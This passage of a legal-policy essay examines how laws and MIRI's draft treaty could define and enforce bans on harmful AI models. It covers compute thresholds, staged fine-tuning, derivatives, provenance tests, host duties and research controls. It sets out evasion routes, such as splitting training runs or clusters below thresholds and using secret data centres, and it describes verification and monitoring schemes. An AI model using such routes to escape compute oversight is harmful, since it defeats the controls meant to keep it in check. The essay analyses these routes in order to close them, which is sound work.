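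MIRI fixed the definition by adding a memory limit. A cluster is now covered if it has more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes in total. The original wording let an evader fill a site with slow chips that had plenty of memory, which is useful because each site has to hold all or part of the model. For example, if a chip had the same memory as an H100 but half its speed, the old definition allowed 32 of them at an unregistered site, and the new one allows 16.

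MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and multiplies the number of sites needed by five. These figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried, so they are rough. The change improves the definition even if the figures are wrong, because an inspector can check the memory at a single site without proving that the site belongs to a network.

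### Changes made in stages

A developer can also split training over time. The one-third test compares a modification with "the original model", but the guidelines don't specify whether to add up the compute of successive modifiers, or which model counts as the original for the second modifier.

Suppose three companies modify a model one after another, each using just under a third of the compute behind the model it received. If each is judged separately, the total becomes

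$$C_{\text{final}} \approx C_0 \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3 \approx 2.37\, C_0$$

where C₀ is the compute behind the first model. The final model has had more than twice as much training as the first, yet none of the three companies has become a provider. If the first model is the original for all of them, the total can still almost double.

Adding up the stages would close this gap but could put the burden on the wrong party. If one company uses 30% of the original compute and a second then uses 4%, the second crosses the threshold even though it made a much smaller change. It may not know what the first company did, especially if it downloaded the model from a public site. The Commission could require modifiers to publish a running total with each model, but hobbyists who merge and fine-tune each other's work would often get the total wrong.

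A fairer rule would add up only the stages that one person carries out, or that several people coordinate. Similarly, American law requires banks to report large cash transactions and makes it an offence to split a deposit into smaller ones to avoid the report. For AI, the prosecution would have to show that the developers planned the stages together, and messages between them might prove it. Unconnected people could still take a model past the limit, but none of them would have set out to evade the law.

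The draft treaty also leaves unclear whether a developer's training runs should be added together. MIRI's team describes its limits in terms of total training FLOP, which suggests that they should. But *Article II* defines a training run as a single process and has no rule for a series of runs. If each run is counted separately, a developer could split his work into a hundred runs, each just below 10²² FLOP, and do nearly 10²⁴ FLOP of training without monitoring.

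### How better algorithms erode a fixed number

Researchers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of compute. MIRI's team expects models trained at its 10²⁴ FLOP cap to be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time any treaty takes effect.

If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in about 3.3 years, and a cap at 10²⁴ would no longer prevent it. To keep that ability out of reach, the cap would also have to halve every year. A cap that began at 10²⁴ would fall to about 10²¹ after ten years, which 16 H100s at half speed reach in a day and a half, so it would restrict university laboratories. The draft treaty tries to avoid this by also restricting research into more efficient training and by letting a technical body change the numbers.

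Chips also get cheaper, so more developers pass any fixed threshold. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more and more unremarkable models while the models just below it become more capable.

Improvements in algorithms distort the one-third ratio less, because they help the original developer as well as the modifier. The ratio is still less reliable when the original model is old, because a company that improves a 2023 model with 2026 methods gets more out of each operation than the first developer did. The Commission also expects more modifiers to exceed the threshold as they use more compute, and has said that its approach may change.

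### The case for a number

The best argument for thresholds is that a developer can tell in advance whether a training run will cross one. A company has to plan and reserve chips before a large run, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use. It could not be as certain in advance whether its model would fall under a ban on models that someone could "easily" modify.

An inspector can also check the figure in two independent ways. One is to multiply the number of weights by the number of training tokens, and the other is to multiply the number of chips by their speed, the hours they ran and the share of their capacity in use. If the cloud bill shows ten times as much computing as the developer reported, the report is incomplete. The inspector can discover this without reading the training data or agreeing with anyone on the model's purpose.

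Thresholds also exempt small users. MIRI says that 16 H100-equivalents cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, about as much hardware as a well-funded university laboratory has, so most household and personal use falls outside its limits. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson defended the one-third test on similar grounds, saying that many European businesses only modify existing models and that the Commission did not want to burden those that make small changes.

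Hacker and Holweg propose to keep a compute threshold and add "consequence scanning", a check on whether the modification introduces a new risk or increases an existing one. If the law applies only when a modification meets both conditions, the developer in case A still isn't covered because his run is too small. If either condition is enough, the law can cover him, but every small business that fine-tunes a model then has to assess its risks. A drafter could limit that burden by requiring the check only for sensitive uses, such as chatbots that talk to people about their mental health.

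## Copies, derivatives and near-variants

Once somebody publishes a model's weights, other people copy, alter and combine them, so a ban that names only the original soon covers a small part of the versions in circulation. Compute thresholds miss most of these changes. A law can instead extend the ban to derivatives, meaning models made from the banned one, or to anything that closely resembles it.

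### How far variants spread

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructs family trees from the records of all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face, using tags that let uploaders name a model's parent. The tree for IBM's language model Granite 3.1 contains 146 derivatives over five generations, and the longest lines in the data run to nearly 40 generations. The true families are probably larger, because a derivative appears in a tree only if its uploader tagged the parent.

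Information about a model can get lost when developers build new models from it. In 15% of 320,065 pairs of parent and child models, the child had a different licence. Most of the changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones, sometimes against the parent's terms. If 15% of models changed licence at every generation and none changed back, only 44% of lines would still carry the original licence after five generations. A child's description page is also about half as long as its parent's on average. If a law relied on each developer to pass on a warning, the warning would probably get lost in the same way.

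Models that have been altered repeatedly attract few downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of Hugging Face downloads to fine-tuned models, 16% to models with continued pre-training and 4% to models with weights rounded to save memory. Models altered two or more times accounted for 7%. If banned models followed the same pattern, a rule that covered only models derived directly from them would miss many files but a much smaller share of use.

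Image models that depict real people are closer to what a ban would target. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected all 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai up to December 2024. These had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022, and 80% were also tagged as LoRA. Some uploaders reported using as few as 20 pictures of the person. The count is rough because uploaders choose the tags, and it excludes models shared privately. The researchers also hand-labelled 15,349 of the more popular Stable Diffusion and Flux models on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 were meant to depict real people, and 96% of these models depicted women.

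Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. Two months later the news site 404 Media reported that more than 5,000 of the removed models had reappeared on Hugging Face.

### Ancestry

California's Senate Bill 1047 contained the best-known legal definition of a derivative. The bill would have imposed safety duties on developers of very large models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* and a summary by the law firm Pillsbury give four kinds of "covered model derivative":

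- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy that somebody has modified after training, other than by fine-tuning
- a copy that somebody has fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- a copy that somebody has combined with other software

The definition is wide. Merging probably falls under the second item, and a program that wraps the model in fixed instructions falls under the fourth. Only the third item limits scale, by setting a ceiling on fine-tuning compute. A covered model took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so the ceiling was always below 30% of the original compute, close to the EU's later one-third test. Fine-tuning that exceeded the ceiling and cost more than $10 million produced a new covered model. According to Zvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, an earlier draft stopped treating a model as a derivative once fine-tuning passed 25% of the original compute.

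SB 1047 used a model's ancestry to assign responsibility and did not ban derivatives as such. According to the California Legislature's digest, it prohibited releasing a covered model or a derivative if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer of the original model therefore had to consider what other people's cheap modifications might do. That is reasonable to ask of a company with a $100 million model, but it would be a heavy burden on a hobbyist whose adapter someone else merges into a more harmful model.

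None of the four items covers distillation, because a student model is not a copy of its teacher. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, originally covered it. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that the Act applied to models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The Act defined distillation as a supervised technique that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". This wording would have excluded a student as large as its teacher, or one trained by reinforcement learning on the teacher's grades.

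New York has removed the distillation clause from the RAISE Act, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. When the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, it will not cover a student model merely because its teacher was a frontier model. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* describes the change as matching California's definition, so the removal is weak evidence that legislators thought distilled models were safe.

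### Similarity

Patent lawyers have long experience with near-variants, because an inventor's rivals can change one detail of a product and claim that the patent doesn't cover their version. In *Graver Tank v. Linde Air Products* (1950), the patent covered a welding material containing silicates of an alkaline earth metal. Linde's product used magnesium, which the patent treated as one of these metals, while Graver's used manganese, which is not an alkaline earth metal. The US Supreme Court still upheld a finding of infringement. It explained that a court may find infringement if a product performs substantially the same function in substantially the same way to obtain the same result. It also asked whether people skilled in the field knew that the ingredients were interchangeable.

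If LoRA were banned, this test would probably extend the ban to PiSSA. Lee and colleagues found that such methods perform about equally well, which is the kind of evidence of interchangeability the Court had in mind. Gradient-free search is harder to classify. It can perform the same function and achieve the same result, but it works in the same "way" only if a court describes the way broadly, as "adjusting weights to raise a score" rather than "following the gradient".

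The Supreme Court limited this freedom in *Warner-Jenkinson v. Hilton Davis* (1997), which requires courts to compare each element of a patent claim separately. An AI statute could do the same with the five fields of a structural definition. A court would then decide separately whether random noise is equivalent to gradients as a search method and whether scores are equivalent to examples as a signal. This would make the comparison more predictable, but the word "substantially" would still cause the trouble it caused under the Analogue Act. That uncertainty would be more serious than in patent law, where an infringer normally pays money, because a developer who guesses wrong about a criminal ban could go to prison.

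The strictest similarity test compares files by their cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from the files' contents. Identical files have the same hash, but changing a single digit of one weight produces a completely different hash, even if the model behaves the same. Hash matching is therefore useful only against exact copies, such as removed models that somebody uploads unchanged to another site.

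### When the tests disagree

Suppose a court has banned a chatbot because it encourages self-harm in 40% of test conversations. A charity takes a copy and fine-tunes it on harmless examples until the behaviour almost disappears. A developer who has never seen the banned chatbot trains another from scratch to encourage self-harm. The table gives invented but plausible results.

| Test | The charity's model | The independent model |
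|---|---|---|
| Did the maker start from the banned model? | Yes | No |
| Does the file's hash match? | No | No |
| Similarity of weights to the banned model (1 is the maximum) | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Same next word as the banned model on neutral prompts | 70% | 35% |
| Encourages self-harm | 0.1% | 38% |

A ban based on ancestry or similar weights covers the charity's harmless model but misses the harmful one, while a ban based on behaviour does the reverse. If the law requires both ancestry and behaviour, it covers neither model, and if either is enough, it covers both. "Similar behaviour" is also ambiguous, as the fourth row shows. The charity's model still answers ordinary prompts much as its parent does, so a general comparison of outputs would link it to the banned model even though the reason for the ban no longer applies to it.

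For this chatbot, a drafter should base the ban on harmful behaviour and treat ancestry only as a reason to test. The case for banning all descendants is stronger if a little more fine-tuning would bring the behaviour back, because anyone who wanted the original could then easily recreate it from the charity's model. Even so, an ancestry rule needs a way to exempt repaired models, such as a test they can pass. Otherwise every later generation would remain illegal, even long after its makers had lost track of where it came from.

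### Testing whether two models share an origin

A prosecutor whose case depends on one model being derived from another has to prove that it was. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test of whether two models were trained independently, using only their weights.

Developers start training from random weights, and the units inside a layer have no natural order. There is therefore no reason to expect unit 57 in one model to resemble unit 57 in another that was trained separately. Fine-tuning normally leaves the units in the same positions, so unit 57 in a fine-tuned copy should resemble unit 57 in the original. The test checks for this resemblance in five steps.

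1. Take the same layer from both models, and list the weights that feed each of its units.
2. Measure how similar every unit in one model is to every unit in the other.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity.
4. Check whether the paired units have the same positions, using a rank correlation:

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

Here h is the number of units, and d is the difference in position between a unit and its partner. If five units each pair with their own number, every d is zero and r is 1. If units 1 to 5 pair with 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences add up to 26 and r is −0.3. Real layers have thousands of units, so a high r almost never happens by chance.

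5. Convert r into a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the models were independent. Then combine the p-values from all L layers:

$$X = -2\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ln p_\ell$$

For independent models with 32 layers, X averages 64. If every layer had a p-value of 0.01, X would be about 295, which would practically never happen by chance.

Zhu and colleagues tried this test on the 210 pairs formed from 21 public models with the same architecture. They found all 69 related pairs, with extremely small p-values. One of the related models had been trained further on 750 billion tokens, or 37.5% of the original training budget, so the test can detect descent after a modification larger than the EU's one-third threshold. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Meta's Llama 2.

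The mathematical guarantee on false alarms depends on assumptions about how developers trained and handled the models. A second version of the test drops these assumptions and also works across different architectures. It has no such guarantee, so its error rate is known only from experiments. On the 141 independent pairs, its results spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should, so a cut-off of 5% would wrongly link about seven of them. All the related pairs scored below 10⁻³⁰⁰, so a court could use a far stricter cut-off and still identify every related pair in this sample.

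The team also trained two models on the same data from different random starts and compared them at four stages. The second version of the test gave p-values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.027. Zhu and colleagues report no false positives, but the last figure would count as one at a 5% cut-off. Four independent tests of unrelated models would give at least one p-value below 0.05 about 19% of the time, so this result is a reason to require a stricter cut-off before finding a violation, not to distrust the test. If a host compared one banned model with 1.86 million unrelated ones, a 5% cut-off would produce about 93,000 false matches, while a cut-off of one in a billion would produce almost none, provided the p-values remain accurate at that extreme.

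The test has two limits that matter more in law than its error rates. It counts a distilled model as independent, because that model's training started from its own random weights. It also can't show whether one model was derived from another or both came from a common source. If a court banned one of Granite's 146 derivatives, the test could link it to the original and to the other 145, even if none of them came from the banned model. Prosecutors would need other evidence to show which model was derived from which.

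*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) warns that extensive further training and the removal of parts of a network can substantially alter the features that weight-based fingerprints rely on. Failure to find a link between two models is therefore weaker evidence against derivation than a strong match is for it.

### Evidence from a model's answers

Investigators often can't get a suspect model's weights, because its provider offers it only through an API. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give the suspect model and its possible parent the same random prompts and count how often both produce the same next token. They then repeat the count between the suspect model and control models known to be unrelated. If the suspect model agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control, the test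 reports a link between the two.

On two collections with more than 600 models in total, 90–95% of the links the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of the real links. Using more prompts helped it find more links but also made it report more false ones, because it began to pick up resemblances between unrelated models. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four controls drawn at random from the more varied collection, fewer than 10% of the reported links were real. When the investigator named a single suspected parent beforehand, nearly all the reported links were real. The largest models had 4 billion weights, and nobody tried to hide anything, so the test may be less accurate in a contested case.

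A test for descent from a banned model would be less reliable in a broad search, where most models are not descendants. Suppose a host has 10,000 models, 100 of which descend from a banned one, and the test finds 85% of the descendants while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 85 models correctly and 99 wrongly. The host could use these results to choose which models to examine, but they are too unreliable for deciding whom to punish.

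US federal judges consider a method's known error rate when they decide whether to admit scientific evidence. This is a problem for much of model-provenance research, because most methods rely on thresholds chosen from experience, as *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A statute also has to define the relationship an expert is testing for. A court could use the definition in *Stemma* (2026) almost unchanged. It counts two models as related if they are identical or one derives from the other, directly or through intermediate models, and excludes models that merely have similar architecture, training or performance.

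Distillation needs its own tests. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) compares how well a suspect model predicts the teacher's written reasoning with how well independent models do. At a significance level of 2%, the test detected every distilled model and flagged no independent one. The result is promising but preliminary, and it needs repeating on more models before it could support a penalty.

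A teacher's owner can also plant a watermark, a slight statistical preference for certain words, and look for it in the student. In *TextSeal* (2026), the mark passed from a model with 14 billion weights to one with 3 billion through training on maths problems. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) also found that its watermark carried over, but false alarms on unmarked students slightly exceeded the 1% target. Watermarks suit the companies behind the distillation bills because these companies want to protect their own models. They would rarely help in case F, because the developer in case A has no reason to mark a model that encourages self-harm.

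### Records, witnesses and the eight cases

Training records, if they survive, can establish why somebody trained a model, which no test of the finished weights can do. A script shows the method, a data list shows what the model learned from, and cloud bills show the dates and scale. Adapter files often come with a settings file that identifies the base model and the rank. An uploader can edit these labels, so they are better evidence against the person who wrote them than in that person's favour.

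Missing records can also be evidence of imitation. In *Graver Tank*, the Court allowed an inference of imitation partly because nothing showed that the rival had developed its product through independent research. A regulator could reasonably draw the same inference against a large company that kept no training logs. In a criminal trial, that inference would come close to making the defendant prove his innocence, so it would be fairer to require companies to keep records and set a modest penalty for failing to do so. SB 1047 would have made developers keep their safety protocols for as long as a model was available plus five years, and a law could apply the same period to training logs.

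Colleagues can explain what a developer was trying to do, and messages written at the time are usually more reliable than later testimony. For hobbyists who work alone, forum posts and model descriptions can also show intent. Where there is no inspection system like the draft treaty's, such evidence may be all that police can find.

| Case | Most useful evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
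| A: full fine-tuning | Comparison with the base model's weights | Purpose, which needs the training data or messages |
| B: adapter, then shared | The adapter file and the host's upload log | Little, if the account leads to a person |
| C: merging | Weight tests against each suspected source | Whether the maker knew what the merge would do |
| D: prompts or steering | Saved instructions, server logs, witnesses | Nearly everything, if nobody kept them |
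| E: gradient-free search | The training script | The method, if only the weights survive |
| F: training on A's outputs | A distillation test and records of the data | Whether the developer knew what the teacher did |
| G: side effect | Data and messages showing another aim | When the developer found out |
| H: research on a detector | A research plan and controls on access | Whether the stated purpose was genuine |

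The weights alone come closest to settling A, B and C, but only on whether one model descends from another. In E, no test with a known error rate can yet identify the search from the weights. Only evidence about people can distinguish G and H from A.

### Maker, host and user

The person who makes a harmful variant usually knows the most about its purpose and should carry the main liability. Makers are also far fewer than users. Hawkins and colleagues found that 2,804 accounts had uploaded the 34,439 celebrity models, and that one account had uploaded 975. Acting against the busiest accounts would remove many models quickly. However, half the accounts had uploaded only one model, and some makers will be anonymous or abroad.

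Hosts are easier to find, and they can remove a file for everyone who hasn't downloaded it yet. Their own rules have a mixed record. As of December 2024, Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represented, yet Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 Stable Diffusion and Flux models there that depicted real people. Civitai's rules at the time restricted the images on its pages but did not clearly forbid the models themselves. Civitai did better with child sexual abuse material, where it reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models and removing five to ten models a month. Nobody knows how many it missed, but Hawkins and colleagues found no models there designed to produce realistic images of children.

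A host can easily check hashes, tags, descriptions, example images and the uploader's history. Because it holds the weights, it can also compare a new model with one it has already removed. Running every model takes more computing but is feasible. At one minute of chip time each, 1.86 million models would take 100 chips about 13 days. Choosing the test prompts is harder, since some models behave badly only after a trigger phrase. Testing whether a model produces abuse images may itself be a crime. A host also can't tell from a file whether its maker is a researcher.

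Existing law mostly makes hosts respond to complaints. The EU's Digital Services Act protects hosts that don't know about illegal content, as long as they remove it promptly once they find out, and it bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields hosts from most civil claims over what users upload, but not from federal criminal law. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, but it doesn't cover the models that produce them.

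A workable duty for large hosts would start when they receive a credible report about a model. If the model has the banned behaviour, they would remove it, block exact copies, share its hash with other hosts and keep the upload records. They would then use a weight test to find related models and check those for the behaviour before removing any. Sharing hashes could have caught any of the Civitai models that people re-uploaded unchanged to Hugging Face. Small sites could follow a simpler version without the weight test. No duty on hosts will cover files that people exchange privately.

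Users have the least information. Someone who downloads a merge of merged models may not know that a distant ancestor was illegal, and the lineage listed on the website may be wrong. Possession should therefore be an offence only if the user knows what the model does, and only for the worst models, such as those made to produce child sexual abuse images. When a host takes a model down, it could give users that knowledge by notifying everyone who downloaded the model, provided it had required them to log in.

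## Approved lists, research permits and bodies that can move the boundary

Under every definition so far, a method is lawful unless it fits the description of something forbidden. A law can instead allow only the methods on an approved list, much as medicines law bars the sale of a new drug until a regulator approves it. Or it can keep an ordinary ban and let an official body change which methods are forbidden as methods change. The draft treaty by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, whose compute caps would stop the largest training runs, uses both approaches.

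### A list of approved methods

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that an international technical body keep an "AI Technique Whitelist". Any training run above 10²² FLOP could use only the techniques on it. The developer would have to report the run before starting and provide all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check the code against the list, and training could begin only after both had approved it in writing. The technical body could approve small changes in advance, so that engineers could adjust a setting during a run without stopping it. It could also pause a run, or a class of runs, if a model showed worrying abilities.

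An approved list prohibits any method it omits, even by oversight, whereas a list of banned methods would allow it. New methods therefore can't escape the rule, but even harmless ones have to wait for permission. Officials would also have to decide how broadly to describe each entry, because developers would dispute what it covers. If LoRA were banned, a developer would argue that PiSSA is a different method, but if LoRA were approved, he would argue that PiSSA is only a version of it.

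The list does little about the chatbot in the test cases, because fine-tuning one would normally take far less than 10²² FLOP. Removing the threshold wouldn't help much, since any usable list would include full fine-tuning and LoRA, and the developers in A and B would pass inspection. Developers might have to wait for approval to use gradient-free search, the method in E, even for insurance claims. A list of approved methods can slow the spread of new techniques, but checking an old technique against it doesn't show what a developer is using that technique for.

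### Five categories of restricted research

MIRI's team wants to restrict research as well as training because better methods would undermine the limits on chips. It cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. To hold the same ability out of reach after t years, the treaty's limit of 16 H100s outside monitored sites would have to fall to

$$\frac{16}{3^{t}}$$

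which is about five chips after one year and less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which the team considers undesirable even if it were possible. Progress can also come in jumps. The same research credits the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with a 7.2-fold saving, or about two years of average progress.

The original *Article VIII*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines Restricted Research in five categories. MIRI's team has since narrowed some of them.

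| Original category | In the revised agreement |
|---|---|
| Better methods for creating frontier models, if they improve capabilities or efficiency | Only if they "significantly" increase capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the compute needed |
| Distributed training, or training suited to consumer hardware | Only if it would allow superintelligence outside monitored sites, or somebody designed it to evade the compute limits |
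| AI paradigms other than machine learning | No separate category, though the general definition still mentions them |
| Advances in making AI chips | Much the same |
| Faster or more efficient AI chips | Much the same |

The change matters for ordinary fine-tuning work because the original first category, read literally, covers a LoRA variant that makes training 1% more efficient. It might also cover the study by Lee and colleagues, since a better way to choose the learning rate makes training more efficient too. The revised wording excludes both, but it depends on two adverbs that, like "greatly accelerate" in S. 5493, have no numerical threshold.

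A Research Controls division would sort restricted research into two levels, Controlled and Banned. Controlled research could continue under monitoring. Nobody could carry out Banned research, which the revised agreement calls "prohibited", and governments could not fund, host, teach or publish it. The revised agreement expressly permits work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, if that work doesn't advance general abilities.

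### One method from discovery to appeal

Suppose France has joined the treaty, and a researcher at a hospital in Lyon is training a model to read scans. She finds a way of updating weights that needs a fifth of the usual computation. Her project was lawful because it concerned one application, but the method works for any model. A training run at the treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could now achieve what used to take 5 × 10²⁴. This gain equals about a year and a half of progress at the rate of threefold a year, and it probably counts as a "dramatic" reduction in computation.

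She would report it to a French agency. *Article IX* requires every member state to have one, with a secure channel for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. The same agency keeps in touch with researchers who work near the boundary and penalises those who cross it. The article includes no deadline for her report and no guarantee that she will avoid punishment. A drafter should add both, because a researcher who fears prosecution may keep quiet.

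The agency would pass her report to the Research Controls division, which would classify the work as controlled or prohibited. Neither version of the treaty sets a deadline for that decision or specifies what she may do while she waits. She could continue controlled work under monitoring, but she would have to stop prohibited work and could not publish the method or teach it to her students. The technical body would decide separately whether to add her method to the whitelist. Until it added the method, no run above 10²² FLOP could use it, even if her research remained lawful.

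Her method might instead fall just outside the existing definition. The Director-General, who heads the technical body, could extend the boundary at once if waiting would pose a security risk. That change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree. The procedure for a change that isn't urgent is less clear. Article VIII refers to Article III for it, but Article III lists the articles whose technical definitions the body may propose to change, and Article VIII isn't on the list. This looks like an oversight, but it would need correcting because the treaty backs its definitions with penalties.

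An appeal would be difficult. She could ask the division to clarify or move the boundary, but the division is the body that ruled against her. Only governments can use the treaty's dispute procedure. If the French agency penalised her, she could defend herself in a French court, but the judge would have to decide whether he could question the division's ruling. An independent panel with a short deadline would solve most of these problems, and it would cost very little compared with the inspection system.

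### The power to redraw the class

Under Article VIII, the division may change the definition of restricted research as well as interpret it, so a sceptic could fairly say that the division decides what the treaty bans. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a later paper by one of the treaty's authors, leaves open which research to prohibit. Legislators would therefore be voting for penalties without knowing what conduct they would eventually cover. The division would also face pressure from companies that want exemptions and from governments that want to hold back each other's industries.

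MIRI's team delegates the decision mainly because it expects the technology to change. It argues that a ban limited to machine learning would encourage developers to look for another route to superintelligence. A note to the original article mentions AlphaGo, a leading AI system of 2016, whose development doesn't fit well into today's stages of pre-training, post-training and use. A treaty written around those stages could go out of date if later systems don't fit them either. The team also wants a technical body that can act within days, and would give each council member a veto to restrain it. Because a private researcher can stumble on something dangerous, as in Lyon, someone also has to be available to answer everyday questions about where the boundary lies.

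These are good reasons to let experts update the definition, but they don't require giving experts unlimited power to do so. The revised agreement contains a limit, because it restricts "only" research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification. If that sentence binds the division, a ban on better spam filters would exceed its powers, but nobody outside the coalition could enforce the limit. NIST's proposed task of defining distillation attacks raises less concern because the resulting standards would be voluntary.

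National law is another obstacle, because each country would have to write its own penalties. After joining the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, countries decided together how much of a pesticide each could keep using. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a US appeals court held that American judges could not enforce those decisions, partly because treating them as law would raise constitutional doubts about giving lawmaking power to an international body. Congress could probably avoid this problem by having an American official adopt each of the division's rulings before it bound anyone.

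### Nuclear secrets and patents

The team's closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954. It made all information about the design of nuclear weapons "restricted data" from the moment anyone produced it, unless officials decided that publication would do no harm. This rule, which lawyers call the "born secret" doctrine, applies even to private citizens who have never seen a government document. The whitelist similarly prohibits training methods by default, unless they are on the list.

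Nobody knows whether the doctrine is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, to stop an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had relied on public material and interviews. A district judge blocked publication, but similar information appeared elsewhere about six months later and the government dropped the case. Scher (2025) pointed out in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the draft treaty, that other courts may consider the ruling but don't have to follow it. The case also shows how hard it is to keep an idea secret once outsiders can work it out. Secrecy would be even harder for AI methods, because many more people have the knowledge and equipment to rediscover them.

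Patent law provides a milder model. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can bar an inventor from publishing or using an invention if disclosure would threaten national security. MIRI's team notes that officials have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography. George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, received one in 1978 for an encryption device. The government withdrew it within a couple of months after his university protested. In peacetime an order lasts a year unless officials renew it, and the inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. The researcher in Lyon would have none of these protections under the draft treaty.

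The United States also used its export rules to restrict the publication of encryption software until the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his own encryption program, won a ruling from a federal appeals court in 1999 that the rules violated the First Amendment. The court later withdrew that opinion, so it isn't binding either, as Scher noted in the talk. MIRI's team uses such precedents to show that governments have been able to adopt similar measures, but doesn't treat them as proof that the measures work.

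### Temporary bans, regular reviews and expiry dates

A legislature can let officials move quickly without giving them permanent control of the definition. Since 1984 the US Attorney General has been able to temporarily put a new drug in Schedule I when necessary to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety". The government used this power against AET after losing the *Forbes* case.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the power in *Touby v. United States* (1991). Daniel and Lyrissa Touby had made a stimulant sold as "Euphoria" while a temporary order covered it, and they argued that only Congress could create a crime. The Court replied that Congress had set real limits by requiring the Attorney General to find an imminent hazard, consider the pattern of abuse and the risk to public health, and give 30 days' notice. The statute bars courts from reviewing a temporary order, but the justices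 read this as allowing defendants to challenge the order at their own trials. An AI statute could copy all these limits, including the right to challenge an order at trial, which is the protection the draft treaty most clearly lacks.

Britain's temporary class drug orders, available since 2011, are more lenient towards users because they criminalise making or selling a drug but not simple possession. The Home Secretary can ban a drug for up to a year, with advice from the government's expert council, but the order lapses unless both houses of Parliament approve it within 40 days. The first order, in April 2012, covered methoxetamine, a substitute for ketamine, and a permanent ban followed in February 2013. A similar order for AI could stop people from distributing a newly discovered method of making harmful chatbots without criminalising everyone who had already downloaded it.

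The European Union gives legislators more control. Its AI Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether the list of prohibited practices needs changing, but the Commission can only propose a change. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to pass it, as they did with the new bans on intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. This process gives developers good warning and the public a say, but it would be too slow for a method that somebody could copy worldwide in an afternoon.

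A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This suits technical definitions because somebody has to check whether the old wording still makes sense, but renewal can become a habit. The temporary US ban on fentanyl-related substances had a two-year limit, and Congress extended it repeatedly before making it permanent. The ban may have deserved to continue, but the deadlines mostly led to short extensions. A sunset clause would work better if the law also required a published report before each vote, covering the methods the definition had failed to cover and the lawful projects it had stopped.

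### Finding forbidden research

A research ban is much harder to check than a cap on training. Scher cites an analysis of the new techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had produced around half of the techniques with less computing capacity than eight H100s. The treaty lets anyone keep twice that capacity unmonitored, so a small team could do useful forbidden research without owning a cluster it had to declare.

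The whitelist would let inspectors catch some of this work later. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers have to test them at scale, and the largest clusters are the easiest for inspectors to find. An inspector who reads the training code and sees an unknown method would have evidence that somebody had done restricted research. This works better than inspecting finished models, since provenance tests can show that two models are related but not who invented the method that produced them. The check fails if a country trains its models in a secret data centre.

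To detect small and secret projects, the treaty relies on questioning and monitoring people. Article IX proposes interviews with researchers, auditors inside high-risk organisations and checks on where former AI researchers now work. The original version also proposed tracking their whereabouts, but the revision omits this. MIRI's team estimates that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, a manageable number for such a system. Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising against secret projects. He points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

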